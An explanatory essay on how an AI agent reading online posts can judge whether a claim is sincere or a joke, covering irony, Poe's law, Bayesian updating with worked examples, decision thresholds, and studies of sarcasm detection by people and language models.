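Liars and ironic speakers both say things they don't believe, but only ironic speakers want their audience to notice. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous imagine that Diana has recommended a restaurant to Nausicaa, who eats a disappointing meal there with Richard. When Nausicaa tells Richard that the food is "really succulent", she wants him to see that she means the opposite. If she says the same thing to Diana out of politeness, she hopes Diana won't find out what she thinks. Her words and her belief are the same both times, so a reader with only a transcript of the sentence couldn't tell which was the lie. Young children tend to take an ironic remark for a mistake, and older ones tend to take it for a lie. In one study, children could not reliably tell irony from deception until they were about 13.

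Satire, deadpan jokes, trolling and hoaxes fall between irony and lying, and they differ in who is meant to see through them and how soon. Satirists expect their regular readers to recognize the form immediately, and if outsiders take an article seriously, that is a side effect. Someone who tells a deadpan joke leaves out the usual signs of joking, knowing that some people will miss it, and may enjoy that. A troll posts to provoke people, and needs at least one person to fall for it while others watch. A hoaxer wants everyone to believe the story at first, but many hoaxers plan to reveal the truth later, whereas a liar hopes nobody will ever find out.

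A real post can belong to more than one of these groups. In 2025 Libera.Chat, a chat network used mainly by open-source software projects, published *Rules for the Computer-Aided Enrichment Center*. The first rule told people to be nice to each other, and a solemn paragraph explained what this meant. According to a note added later, the page was both an April Fools' prank and a protest against the burden that language models place on communities like Libera.Chat. Anyone who read the page that day had to recognize both the joke and the sincere opinion behind it without the note.

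### Common ground and overhearers

One clue was the name "Computer-Aided Enrichment Center", which comes from the greeting at the start of *Portal*, a video game many of the network's users would know. Clark calls this kind of shared background *common ground*, meaning what people know, believe and assume together, and know that they have in common. Grice's account already depends on something similar, since a hearer can work out an unstated meaning only from information that both sides have and assume the other has.

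An *overhearer*, in Clark's terms, is someone who can follow a conversation but has no part in it. Speakers design what they say for the people they are addressing, so an overhearer may understand every word and still misunderstand what the speaker means. In a 1989 experiment by Michael Schober and Clark, one person described abstract shapes so that a partner could put them in order. Overhearers who listened to the whole conversation made more mistakes than the partners, who could ask questions until a description was clear.

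An agent reading an old thread is an overhearer. Most posters never thought about such a reader, so they had no reason to explain their jokes. Some speakers exclude overhearers on purpose. Grice describes two adults who speak obscurely in front of a child, hoping to understand each other without the child following. Forum members can do the same to newcomers, and now to software. On the pretense account, an agent that takes the suitcase review as praise is in the position of the naive shopper whom the reviewer was only pretending to address.

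An agent can make up for some kinds of missing common ground better than others. Some common ground is shared by a whole community, such as knowledge of *Portal* or of how plumbers talk. A language model trained on text about many communities may have more of this knowledge than a typical visitor to the forum. The rest is shared only by particular people. If two users have joked for years about one member's terrible cooking, a compliment on his soup means something to them that general knowledge wouldn't reveal.

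Part of the common ground between writers is the previous comment. *Sarcasm Analysis using Conversation Context* (Ghosh, Fabbri and Muresan, 2018) gives the example of a tweet calling something "awesome" and one more reason to feel great about flying. The sarcasm becomes obvious from the tweet it answers, which said that airlines keep the window shades open at takeoff and landing so that people can see a fire after an accident. An agent can easily restore this kind of common ground by fetching the parent post.

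### How a forum's rules change a sentence

Communities sometimes write down their common ground as rules. The best-known rule of r/nosleep, a Reddit horror-story forum with more than 17 million members, is also the title of a CrimeReads article, *Everything is true here, even if it's not*. Writers on the forum tell their stories in the first person, as things that happened to them, and often ask readers for help. Readers are expected to play along in the comments.

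Suppose someone writes, "There is a second door in my basement that wasn't there yesterday." In a home repair forum, this would be an assertion, and a reader might worry about a break-in or the writer's health. On r/nosleep, it begins a story. Everyone who knows the subreddit's rule understands that the writer isn't committing to the truth of the sentence, and so isn't asserting it.

The rule also changes what the replies mean. On r/nosleep, a reply such as "Get out of the house now" is written in character, and because rules of this kind discourage objections, a lack of objections is no reason to believe the story. Francisco reports in Inverse that some commenters break character to praise the writing. Such a comment is strong evidence that the post is fiction, but the absence of one is little evidence that the post is sincere.

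Even the rule requires interpretation, because an agent that read only "Everything is true here" would miss the second half of the sentence, which takes the claim back. According to an older, blunter version of the rules page, which Manders quotes in *The Best Of Reddit's No Sleep Stories*, the stories are "usually not" true, and doubters are like people who heckle a film because monkeys don't fly. "Usually" leaves open the possibility that a story is true, so an agent should conclude only that the writers haven't vouched for anything posted there, not that all of it is false.

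*Participatory Storytelling* (Elstermann, 2023) examines how the text around these stories, including the comments, guides the way people read them. By contrast, r/AskHistorians, another Reddit forum, removes joke answers under its rules, so a surprising claim that remains there is more likely to be sincere than the same claim elsewhere.

### Poe's law

In 2005, during an argument about evolution on a Christian web forum, Nathan Poe wrote that someone will mistake any parody of a creationist for the real thing unless it includes a winking smiley or some other obvious sign of humor. People now call this Poe's law and apply it to extreme views of every kind.

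Parody works by exaggerating, and readers recognize the exaggeration by comparing it with what people sincerely say. When some people sincerely hold very extreme views, a parody can't exaggerate much further, so it looks like another sincere post. Readers may also dismiss a sincere extremist as a joker. Writers could prevent this confusion by labeling their jokes, but a label tends to spoil them. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous note that irony requires the speaker to leave the attitude unstated.

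Poe's law is a law only in a loose sense. It predicts that somebody will be fooled, which is nearly certain on a large forum, but not how many people will be. It is still a reason for an agent not to treat every absurd post as a joke. People have sincerely recommended drinking turpentine to cure parasites. If the user wants medical advice, the agent should reject such a recommendation whether or not it is a parody. But if the user asks what people in an online group believe, the agent has to judge which posts are sincere, because filtering out absurd posts would make the group look more sensible than it is.

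### The cues a reader can use

An agent can find only two of the common cues in the post itself, without the thread. One is implausible content. People recognize irony more easily when a statement conflicts with what they know, but Mazzarella and Pouscoulous argue that such a conflict is neither necessary nor sufficient. If Diana likes a restaurant and praises it, Nausicaa should not assume Diana is joking just because Nausicaa disagrees. Sincere advice can also sound ridiculous. For years people recommended putting a failing hard drive in the freezer, and many of them meant it. A joke about printer settings, meanwhile, may sound reasonable.

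The other cue in the text is exaggeration. Words such as "best" and "greatest" are so common in sarcasm that one collection of forum posts used by Ghosh and colleagues has a separate category for exaggeration. But delighted customers and advertisers use the same words, and deadpan writers avoid them. Writing also lacks a tone of voice, though this may matter less than it seems to. According to the overview *Irony*, some researchers think that even speech has no distinctive ironic tone, and that speakers merely do something that contrasts with the context.

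An agent has to look up the remaining cues. Replies are often the most useful, since people laugh, groan or correct the writer, but they may also continue a joke without marking it as one. In a thread about a religious founder's drinking, Ghosh and colleagues found a sarcastic comment that it must have been good stuff to keep him under the influence for so long. The next user answered that perhaps he had been on other drugs, like the early writers of the Bible. A program looking for "haha" or "nice one" would find nothing in that reply. Earnest replies are also unreliable, because their writers may have missed the joke.

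How often people joke on a forum gives a starting probability that a post there is a joke, but it doesn't settle any single case. People joke on serious forums, as the glue comment shows, and someone on a humor forum may have a real emergency.

An agent has good reason to be suspicious of a post dated April 1, provided the date is that of the original post and not of a later copy. The post may still be sincere, however. Google announced Gmail on April 1, 2004, and many people thought its free gigabyte of storage was a joke.

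Finally, an agent can look at the author's history. In experiments that Mazzarella and Pouscoulous review, people judged the same remark to be more sarcastic when a comedian made it than when an English professor did. Ghosh and colleagues describe programs that search a user's earlier tweets for a change of attitude, because sudden praise for something the user has always criticized may be sarcastic. The praise may also be sincere, for example because the company fixed the product, so a program that relied on this cue alone would discount praise from customers who had changed their minds.

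## Calculating how much a post should change a belief

The clues around a post usually only make it more or less likely that the author was joking, so an agent has to combine that likelihood with how plausible the claim was to begin with. It can do this using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, without first settling what the author intended.

Suppose a user's photo editor keeps crashing, and the agent finds one comment about the problem: "Delete the presets folder. Hasn't crashed since." The writer may be sharing a fix that worked, or may find it funny to trick strangers into deleting their saved settings. The probabilities below are round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow. Nobody has measured them on a real forum.

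### A model with two kinds of author

Before reading the comment, the agent gives the remedy a 0.3 probability of working, which is its *prior*. It also believes that 90% of the forum's authors are sincere and the rest are joking. Sincere authors recommend the remedy with probability 0.6 if it works. If it doesn't, they still recommend it with probability 0.1, because people sometimes credit a remedy when the crashes stopped for another reason. Jokers prefer bad advice, so they recommend it with probability 0.05 if it works and 0.3 if it doesn't.

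| Case | Chance of the case | Chance of the comment in that case | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere author, remedy works | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.6 | 0.162 |
| Sincere author, remedy fails | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.1 | 0.063 |
| Joker, remedy works | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.0015 |
| Joker, remedy fails | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | 0.3 | 0.021 |

The agent has seen the comment, so only the last column matters. Its entries add up to 0.2475, and the two rows in which the remedy works contribute 0.1635 of that. The new probability that the remedy works, called the *posterior*, is therefore 0.1635 / 0.2475, or about 0.66. The two rows in which the author is sincere contribute 0.225, so the probability that the author is sincere is 0.225 / 0.2475, or about 0.91.

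The same calculation works for any share *s* of sincere authors:

P(comment | works) = 0.6*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*) = 0.05 + 0.55*s*

P(comment | fails) = 0.1*s* + 0.3(1 − *s*) = 0.3 − 0.2*s*

P(works | comment) = 0.3(0.05 + 0.55*s*) / [0.3(0.05 + 0.55*s*) + 0.7(0.3 − 0.2*s*)]

The posterior is 0.66 if 90% of authors are sincere, 0.41 if 50% are, and 0.21 if 20% are. Trusting posts by default means starting with *s* near 1, but even when *s* is 1 the posterior is only 0.72, because sincere people make mistakes. The table would need extra rows to cover sellers who recommend whatever earns them a commission.

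At 20%, the comment lowers the probability that the remedy works. The first two formulas are equal when *s* is one third, and below that share the comment is evidence against the remedy. The threshold is below one half because whether the remedy works changes a sincere author's chance of recommending it by 0.5, but a joker's by only 0.25.

This reversal happens only if jokers avoid remedies that work. If they recommended the presets remedy with probability 0.2 whether or not it worked, the comment would raise the probability that it works from 0.3 to 0.4, even on the forum where 20% of authors are sincere. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares two well-known models that treat unreliable sources differently. In Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's model, an unreliable source answers at random. In Erik Olsson's, a source can also be *anti-reliable*,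 meaning that it tends to report the opposite of the truth. Olsson's model seems to suit a prank that is funny because the advice does damage. Bovens and Hartmann's suits a joke that has nothing to do with whether the advice works. An agent should learn less from a forum full of such jokes, but it should not treat a recommendation there as evidence against the remedy.

People do treat some sources as anti-reliable. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, asked 99 people to rate how convincing claims were from 0 to 10, then to rate them again after learning who made them. Claims about cough remedies, for example, came from either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Reliable sources raised the ratings by about 1.8 points, and unreliable ones lowered them by 0.7. A second group of 79 people showed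 the same pattern more strongly. But the drop may reflect prejudice as much as sound inference, since a drug addict has no obvious tendency to recommend the wrong cough remedy.

### Why an implausible claim casts doubt on its author

Now suppose the comment recommends something much stranger, such as putting the laptop in the freezer, and the agent's prior is 0.01. If the other numbers stay the same, a sincere author would recommend this with probability 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.105, and a joker with probability 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.2975. The probability that this author is sincere is then

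(0.9 × 0.105) / (0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 0.2975) ≈ 0.76

instead of 0.91. The agent has learned nothing new about the forum or the writer. The content of the comment alone has made a joke more likely. The remedy's own probability rises from 0.01 to about 0.04.

Collins and colleagues found a similar effect when they asked another 131 people to rate the sources instead of the claims. Trust in a source fell by about 1.1 points after an unexpected claim, such as that Valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, and rose by about half a point after an expected one. The rise appeared again in a second group, but the fall in that group was too small to be conclusive.

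Language models may do the opposite and give too little weight to what they already believe. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) measured how much weight a model gives its original opinion of an answer after someone proposes that answer. Bayes' rule gives the original opinion a weight of 1, but nine models working on arithmetic gave it between 0.20 and 0.65. An agent that used a weight of 0.4 and otherwise reasoned correctly would give the freezer remedy a probability of 0.42 after one comment, ten times too high. The weights may differ for forum posts, but an error of this size would matter.

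### From a probability to an action

Whether 0.66 is high enough depends on what the agent is about to do. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *B* the gain from acting on it if it is true, and *C* the loss from acting on it if it is false. Acting is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average, and doing nothing is worth 0, so the agent should act only if

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Medical researchers have proposed the same rule for deciding when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, though doctors have not widely adopted it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the same formula for the threshold, 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), but uses *H* for the loss, which here is the net harm of treating a healthy patient.

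Suppose a working editor is worth 1 unit to the user, and losing years of saved presets without fixing the editor is a loss of 9 units. The agent should then delete the folder only if the probability that this will work is above 0.9. At 0.66, deleting it would leave the user about 2.4 units worse off on average. Proof that the author was sincere would raise the probability only to 0.72, so the agent needs more evidence about the remedy.

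The same comment can still support an answer. The agent might write, "One commenter stopped the crashes by deleting the presets folder. I haven't confirmed this, so back the folder up first." If the remedy fails, the user loses a few minutes. If that loss is 0.5, the bar is one third, which the comment clears on a forum where 90% or 50% of authors are sincere, but not where 20% are. The agent can also rename the folder instead of deleting it, which tests the remedy nearly as well and is something the user can undo. If that cuts the loss to 1, the bar falls to 0.5 and the agent may go ahead.

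Djulbegovic and colleagues add two cautions that also apply to agents. First, people value gains and losses differently, so the threshold should reflect the preferences of the person who will bear the result. For a user who minds losing the presets twice as much, the threshold is 18/19, or about 0.95. Second, the calculation must count the probability only once. An agent counts it twice if it sets *C* low because the remedy will probably work and then multiplies *C* by the chance of failure.

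### When another source is worth checking

Checking is worth something only if the result could change what the agent does. Suppose the software maker's support site lists the remedy with probability 0.9 if it works and 0.05 if it doesn't. If the agent finds it there, the probability rises from 0.66 to 0.97 and the agent can delete the folder. If not, it leaves the folder alone. The average value of this plan is

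0.66 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.34 × 0.05 × 9 ≈ 0.44

The agent would do nothing and gain nothing without the check, so the check is worth making if the time, money or delay it involves amounts to less than 0.44 units.

Looking for a second comment of the same kind would not change the agent's decision. Even if another author independently recommended the remedy, the probability would be 0.898, just below the threshold, and the agent would still leave the folder alone. Looking for two more comments could change the decision, because three independent recommendations would bring the probability to 0.976.

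*The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) turns this reasoning into two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, order a test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. If checking the support site carries a penalty of 0.05 units, the agent's thresholds are about 0.37 and 0.98. It should check the site if it found the comment on a forum where 90% or 50% of authors are sincere, and ignore the comment if only 20% are. An action with a smaller penalty would have different thresholds.

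### Ten replies to one joke

Under the comment, ten people have written things like "Worked for me too" and "Deleted mine, now I can hear colors." If 90% of authors are sincere, a single comment is about 4.5 times (0.545 / 0.12) as likely if the remedy works as if it doesn't. An agent that treated ten such recommendations as independent would multiply the odds by 4.5 ten times and end up at more than a million to one in favor of deleting the folder.

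That multiplication is correct only if each writer would have recommended the remedy without seeing the other posts. Kawada and Kellis point out that a second message that depends entirely on the first should not change the belief any further. People who play along with a joke would do so whether or not the remedy worked, so their replies add no evidence that it works.

Ten playful replies that appear to confirm the remedy can make it less credible, because they are evidence that the comment was a joke. Suppose 5% of sincere comments and 50% of jokes get ten such replies. Multiplying the sincere rows of the table by 0.05 and the joking rows by 0.5 lowers the probability that the author was sincere from 0.91 to 0.5, and the probability that the remedy works from 0.66 to 0.39.

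Some models mistakenly treat copies of a report as independent evidence. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) describes tests in which models judged claims about invented people, supported by reports from invented news outlets. Two smaller models accepted far more lies when the number of reports rose from one to three, even when a note explained that all the reports reprinted one wire story. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the lies when it had the note. A forum thread has no such note, so an agent has to work out who copied whom.

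Asking several models whether a comment is a joke may not help much either, because they may make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines models that judge which of two AI systems gives better answers. Treating their votes as independent produced a statistically significant winner in up to 28% of comparisons where a test that allowed for shared errors found none. Models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company.

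### Working out what an ironic speaker means

The two-author model discounts jokes but doesn't infer what an ironic author means. In *Let's talk (ironically) about the weather*, Kao and Goodman (2015) built a model that infers the intended meaning of ironic remarks, such as "The weather is terrible!" on a sunny day. It is a *rational speech act* model, in which a listener interprets words by considering why a sensible speaker would have chosen them.

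The listener has to infer the state of the weather (*w*), the speaker's feeling about it (*A*) and the topic the speaker wants to address (*q*). The topic may be the weather itself, whether the feeling is positive or negative (its *valence*), or how strong the feeling is (its *arousal*). The reasoning goes as follows:

1. An imaginary literal listener believes the words. On hearing "terrible", this listener concludes that the weather is terrible and that the speaker probably has strong, negative feelings about it.
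2. The speaker chooses words *u* that would give the literal listener the right idea about the topic, even if they give the wrong idea about everything else. The probability of choosing *u*, written *S*(*u* | *w*, *A*, *q*), is proportional to the probability that the literal listener would then assign to the truth about *q*, raised to a power λ. A higher λ means a speaker who picks the best words more consistently.
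3. The real listener works backward from the words, combining this speaker with what they already know:

*L*(*w*, *A* | *u*) ∝ P(*w*) P(*A* | *w*) Σ P(*q*) *S*(*u* | *w*, *A*, *q*), summed over the topics *q*

On a sunny day P(*w*) is tiny for terrible weather, so the listener needs another explanation for the word. Even a literal listener would correctly infer from "terrible" how strongly the speaker feels, though not whether the feeling is positive or negative. The listener can therefore infer that the speaker is delighted. When Kao and Goodman removed arousal from the model and kept only valence, the modeled listener took "terrible" literally even when the weather looked amazing, because a happy speaker would have no reason to choose the word.

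To get the model's priors, Kao and Goodman showed 49 people nine pictures of sunny, cloudy, rainy or snowy weather. The participants judged how someone looking at each scene would rate the weather and feel about it. Another 59 people then saw the pictures with a remark that used one of five words, from "terrible" to "amazing". They judged how ironic the remark was, what the speaker really thought of the weather and how the speaker felt. "Terrible" scored 0.90 for irony with a sunny picture and 0.15 with a bad-weather picture.

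The table gives the correlation between these judgments and several versions of the model. The last row estimates the highest correlation possible, given how much people's answers varied.

| Version | Weather | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the words literally | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Ignores the words, uses only the picture | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Valence only | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
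| Valence and arousal | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Best possible | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

The full model does well, although Kao and Goodman tuned three of its parameters to the same judgments. The second row shows how much of the answer came from the picture, which is a problem for an agent. An agent that retrieves "Great weather for a barbecue" from an old thread cannot see the weather the poster was describing. It would have to find the date and place and look up the weather.

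Kao and Goodman acknowledge that their model leaves out echo and pretense. Bergen (2019), in *Verbal Irony, Pretense, and the Common Ground*, proposed a rational speech act model in which speakers pretend to convey something about the common ground. Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025), in *(RSA)²*, modeled a hidden choice between speaking literally and ironically instead of the speaker's feelings, much like the sincere and joking authors above. Their model's average error on the weather data was 0.123, slightly lower than the 0.128 of Kao and Goodman's model. But they took the probability that each remark was ironic from the human participants, and an agent most needs to work out that probability.

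When Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues had a small language model estimate that number for short stories, it gave irony an average probability of 0.88 in the ironic stories, but gave literal speech only 0.55 in the sincere ones. Their best version interpreted irony better than the same language model did without the hidden choice, but it gave the correct reading of sincere remarks an average probability of 0.77, compared with 0.95 without the choice. An agent that checks for irony may likewise misread sincere posts as ironic.

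### Unknown base rates and surprising truths

One objection is that no agent knows what share of a forum's authors are sincere. It can't learn this from the disputed post alone. Merdes and colleagues simulated agents that received ten reports about a claim from one source and adjusted their trust according to how well each report fitted what they already believed. These agents judged the claim hardly more accurately than an agent whose trust never changed. Those that began by mildly trusting a source that was usually wrong did not discover that it was unreliable. Knowing how often claims of that kind were true helped only in some cases.

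To judge a forum's credibility, an agent can start with posts whose truth it can establish separately. For example, it could take forty old threads there about problems with known solutions and count how many of the recommendations were jokes. In Hu and Ho's model, from *Common sense reasoning about credibility*, a listener can similarly judge a source's credibility only by starting from some shared knowledge.

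A rough estimate may be good enough. For a single comment, the agent can use its average guess for *s*, because the probability of the comment changes linearly with *s*. It can also try a range of values. If between 70% and 95% of authors are sincere, the presets remedy has a probability between 0.54 and 0.69, and every value in that range supports the hedged answer but not the deletion. The agent should vary its other guesses too. If sincere authors recommended a useless remedy with probability 0.02 instead of 0.1, the posterior with 90% of authors sincere would be 0.83, still too low to justify deleting anything. If reasonable guesses lead to different decisions, the agent has good reason to look for more evidence.

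The post raised the probability that the freezer remedy works to 0.04, four times the prior. That seems a fair response to one stranger, though one could object that the method dismisses surprising truths, since the agent will have ignored good advice if the remedy works. The more serious risk is penalizing the claim twice. The strange advice lowers the probability that the author is sincere from 0.9 to 0.76, and an agent might then rerun the whole calculation with 0.76 in place of 0.9. It would get 0.03, because it had counted the strangeness of the advice against the remedy a second time.

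Additional witnesses can make a surprising claim credible, sometimes more credible than an ordinary one. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, call this "too odd not to be true" reasoning. Suppose a comment blames the crashes on one obscure font, and the prior probability that the font is the cause is 0.01. Hardly anyone would name that font by accident or as a joke, so if it is harmless, sincere authors and jokers each name it with probability 0.02. If it is the cause, sincere authors name it with probability 0.6 and jokers still with 0.02. On the forum with 90% sincere authors, one comment raises the probability that the font is the cause to 0.21, two independent comments raise it to 0.88, and three raise it to 0.995. Three independent comments blaming the presets folder, which had a prior of 0.3, raise its probability to only 0.976.

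The font's lead disappears if the three authors read the same thread. Odd recommendations often spread online because they are odd, and a famous prank may appear in hundreds of places in nearly the same words. An agent that finds a strange claim repeated should therefore look for the earliest copy, and for details that a later writer could not have taken from it, such as a different program version or error message.

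## Experiments on recognising sarcasm in writing

The calculations in the last section assumed that an agent can estimate how likely a post is to be a joke. Experiments give some idea of how well people and language models do this. Most of these experiments concern sarcasm, the mocking form of verbal irony, so they are less informative about deadpan jokes and hoaxes.

### How well people recognize sarcasm

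Writers overestimate how well their tone comes across. In an experiment from Kruger and colleagues' *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005), one member of each pair sent the other short statements about everyday topics, some serious and some sarcastic. Senders expected their partners to judge about 78% of them correctly. Partners who heard the statements got 73% right, but those who read them in emails got 56%, hardly better than guessing. Kruger and colleagues suggest that writers "hear" the sentence in the tone they intend and have trouble imagining it without that tone. Someone who posts a joke on a forum may not mark it as one for the same reason.

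Knowing the writer may not help much. The Association for Psychological Science's *You're Joking* describes three later studies by Monica Riordan and Lauren Trichtinger, who found that people were poor at judging the emotional tone of emails from both friends and strangers.

Public posts are closer to what an agent reads. In *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users for links to one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had already posted. The users also explained why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrote it in plain words. After quality checks, 777 sarcastic and 3,707 non-sarcastic tweets remained. This method records *intended* sarcasm (what the author meant as sarcastic) rather than *perceived* sarcasm (what other readers take to be sarcastic).

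To compare intended sarcasm with perceived sarcasm, Oprea and Magdy had three other people judge each of 459 tweets and took the majority view. These readers recognized 61 of the 87 tweets that were sarcastic according to their authors. They also saw sarcasm in 50 of the other 372, so 45% of the tweets they judged sarcastic were not meant that way. Some of the sarcasm they missed depended on facts no stranger could have known. One tweet thanked a writer for being so entertaining at a book signing, but its author explained that the writer had berated them and accused them of lying about a flight to Singapore.

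The readers were right about 83% of the tweets, which sounds respectable until one notices that calling every tweet sincere would have been right 81% of the time. Researchers therefore usually report an F1 score, which combines two other measures. *Precision* is the share of flagged posts that really are sarcastic, and *recall* is the share of sarcastic posts that get flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

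The readers' precision was 0.55 and their recall 0.70, for an F1 of 0.62. The best of seven detection programs had an F1 of only 0.36, and flagging every tweet would have scored 0.32. The same program had reached 0.87 on an older collection of tweets that their writers had marked with hashtags such as #sarcasm. Oprea and Magdy do not make clear whether they retrained the programs on the new tweets, so the drop may reflect either the different labels or a shortage of training examples.

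Where readers come from also affects how they judge sarcasm. Oprea and Magdy cite a study in which Indian linguists relabelled tweets that Americans had already judged. The Indians disagreed with the Americans, and with one another, more than the Americans disagreed among themselves. Models may have similar trouble. According to IBM Think's *AI understands you?*, Aditya Joshi and colleagues found in 2025 that leading language models did considerably worse on Indian English than on British or Australian English.

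### What the "/s" tag captures

Asking writers about each post is slow, so larger collections rely on labels that writers have already supplied. *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm* (Khodak, Saunshi and Vodrahalli, 2017) presents the Self-Annotated Reddit Corpus (SARC), which contains 533 million comments posted between 2009 and 2017, about 1.3 million of them ending with the sarcasm tag "/s". Khodak and colleagues kept only comments by people who had used the tag by the month of the comment, since others might not know about it. They also left out replies to sarcastic comments, because people often answer sarcasm with unmarked sarcasm.

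The "/s" tag is reliable when it appears. In a hand check of 500 tagged comments, only 1% used it for something other than sarcasm. However, 2% of 500 untagged comments were clearly sarcastic. Tagged sarcasm makes up only 0.25% of the corpus, so unmarked sarcasm would outnumber it by about eight to one. This estimate is rough because it rests on ten comments, and the raters may have missed sarcasm that depended on an author's history or the week's news.

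A missing "/s" therefore gives an agent almost no evidence that a comment is sincere. On these figures, about 2.25% of all comments are sarcastic, and learning that a comment has no tag lowers the probability of sarcasm only to 2%. Tagged sarcasm was also less common in well-moderated and specialist communities, such as Reddit's science forum, than in controversial ones.

Counting only tagged comments also leaves out some sarcasm. A writer who thinks the sarcasm is obvious doesn't need a tag, and a deadpan writer won't use one. *Representing Social Media Users for Sarcasm Detection* (2018) points out that the tagged comments are therefore mostly sarcasm that the writer considered ambiguous enough to mark. Older tweets suggest that these writers were right about the ambiguity. When people judged 831 tweets with the original hashtag, such as #sarcasm, removed, they called 58% of them non-sarcastic.

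A test built from SARC can be unfair to a detector because it removes the sarcasm tag from comments whose writers thought readers would need it, and because it counts correctly detected sarcasm as an error if the writer didn't tag it.

People did fairly well on an easier version of the SARC task. Khodak and colleagues showed five people 100 pairs of replies to the same comment, with the conversation so far, and asked which reply was sarcastic. Individuals were right 82% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 92% of the time. Programs that only counted words and word pairs reached 73% to 76%, partly because "obviously" and "totally" are common in sarcastic replies. An agent has a harder task because it isn't told that exactly one of two posts is sarcastic.

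Programs can also detect sarcasm better when they see the conversation. Ghosh and colleagues found that a neural network that read the previous post separately from the reply did better than one that read only the reply. Earlier studies they review found little benefit from context, and they suspect that merging the two texts too early hides the clash between them. They also describe an experiment in which a program tended to fail on the Reddit comments for which human readers had asked to see more of the thread.

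### How language models score

Hu and colleagues made an early comparison of models with people in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (2023), using short stories and multiple-choice questions about what a character meant. The largest models did well overall but had more trouble with humor and irony. When they were wrong, they tended to choose the literal meaning, as people did.

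Later tests used real posts. *SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared eleven language models on six collections of posts. GPT-4 Turbo did best, but smaller programs trained specifically to detect sarcasm were better on average. When given two worked examples, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.80 on online debate posts that other readers had labeled, but only 0.52 on tweets that their own authors had labeled.

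Most of the gap may come from the mix of tweets in the test, rather than from models recognizing perceived sarcasm better than intended sarcasm. The published rates imply that GPT-4 Turbo caught 34 of the 38 sarcastic tweets and wrongly flagged 58 of the 261 others. Because there were so many more sincere tweets than sarcastic ones, even a moderate rate of false alarms made its precision low. The table shows the results the same model would get on posts with a different mix if its error rates stayed the same.

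| Share of posts that are sarcastic | Share of flagged posts that are sarcastic | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0.85 |
| 13% (the actual test) | 37% | 0.52 |
| 2% (about the rate of untagged sarcasm in SARC) | 8% | 0.14 |

The last row is the most relevant to an agent searching ordinary forums. Out of 1,000 posts, the model would correctly flag about 18 as sarcastic and wrongly flag about 218. An agent that discarded every flagged post would lose more than a fifth of the sincere posts to avoid the few sarcastic ones it caught. It would do better to use the flag as one more input to Bayes' rule.

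A high F1 can be just as misleading when sarcasm is common. LLaMA 2, a small open model, scored 0.74 on the debate posts without any examples in its prompt, not far behind GPT-4 Turbo. It got that score by labelling nearly every post sarcastic, and only 59% of its labels were correct.

Oprea and Magdy's readers caught 70% of the sarcastic tweets and wrongly flagged 13% of the others, while GPT-4 Turbo caught 89% and wrongly flagged 22%. The comparison is loose because the tweets were different and a sample of 38 is small, but the model seems to have been more inclined than people to label tweets sarcastic, and may have been no worse at telling sarcastic tweets from the rest.

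Scores also depend on how researchers prompt the model. Yi, Xia and Long (2025), in *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning*, tested GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash on six collections without giving the models examples. When they only asked whether a post included irony, the models' F1 scores averaged 0.45 and 0.48. When they used three prompts that were more detailed and took the majority answer, both models averaged 0.71, almost as good as programs trained on each collection. Those programs transferred badly to other collections, with one reaching 0.80 on the debate posts it had learned from but only 0.30 on tweets labeled by their authors.

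More reasoning did not reliably help the models of that period. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, asking for step-by-step reasoning worked less well than showing examples. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) gave models sets of three Reddit posts with replies, drawn from data labeled by "/s". An answer counted as correct only if all three judgments were right, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. GPT-4o got 38.5%, while two models built for extended reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, got 28.5% and 24%.

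These scores are low partly because a model must judge all three replies correctly. If the three judgments were independent and equally hard, a score of 38.5% would correspond to about 73% accuracy on each reply. Kazemi and colleagues also designed their benchmark to be difficult for the models of early 2025, and some tagged comments may be impossible to recognize as sarcastic without the tag.

The newest scores are much higher. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) tested 59 inexpensive models on 1,000 machine-written posts about academic research. Half were sarcastic posts that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, had misread. Several models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, recognized all 500 as sarcastic. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, recognized 4%.

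The sarcasm in these posts can be subtle. One writer is "deeply impressed" by a trial in which two minutes of mindfulness before an exam raised scores by 0.8 points out of 100, and admires the sweeping implications for the curriculum. Only 11 of the 59 models recognised the mockery, and the rest took it for sincere praise. Such posts test whether a model notices that the evidence is too weak to justify the praise, which is also useful when reading product reviews.

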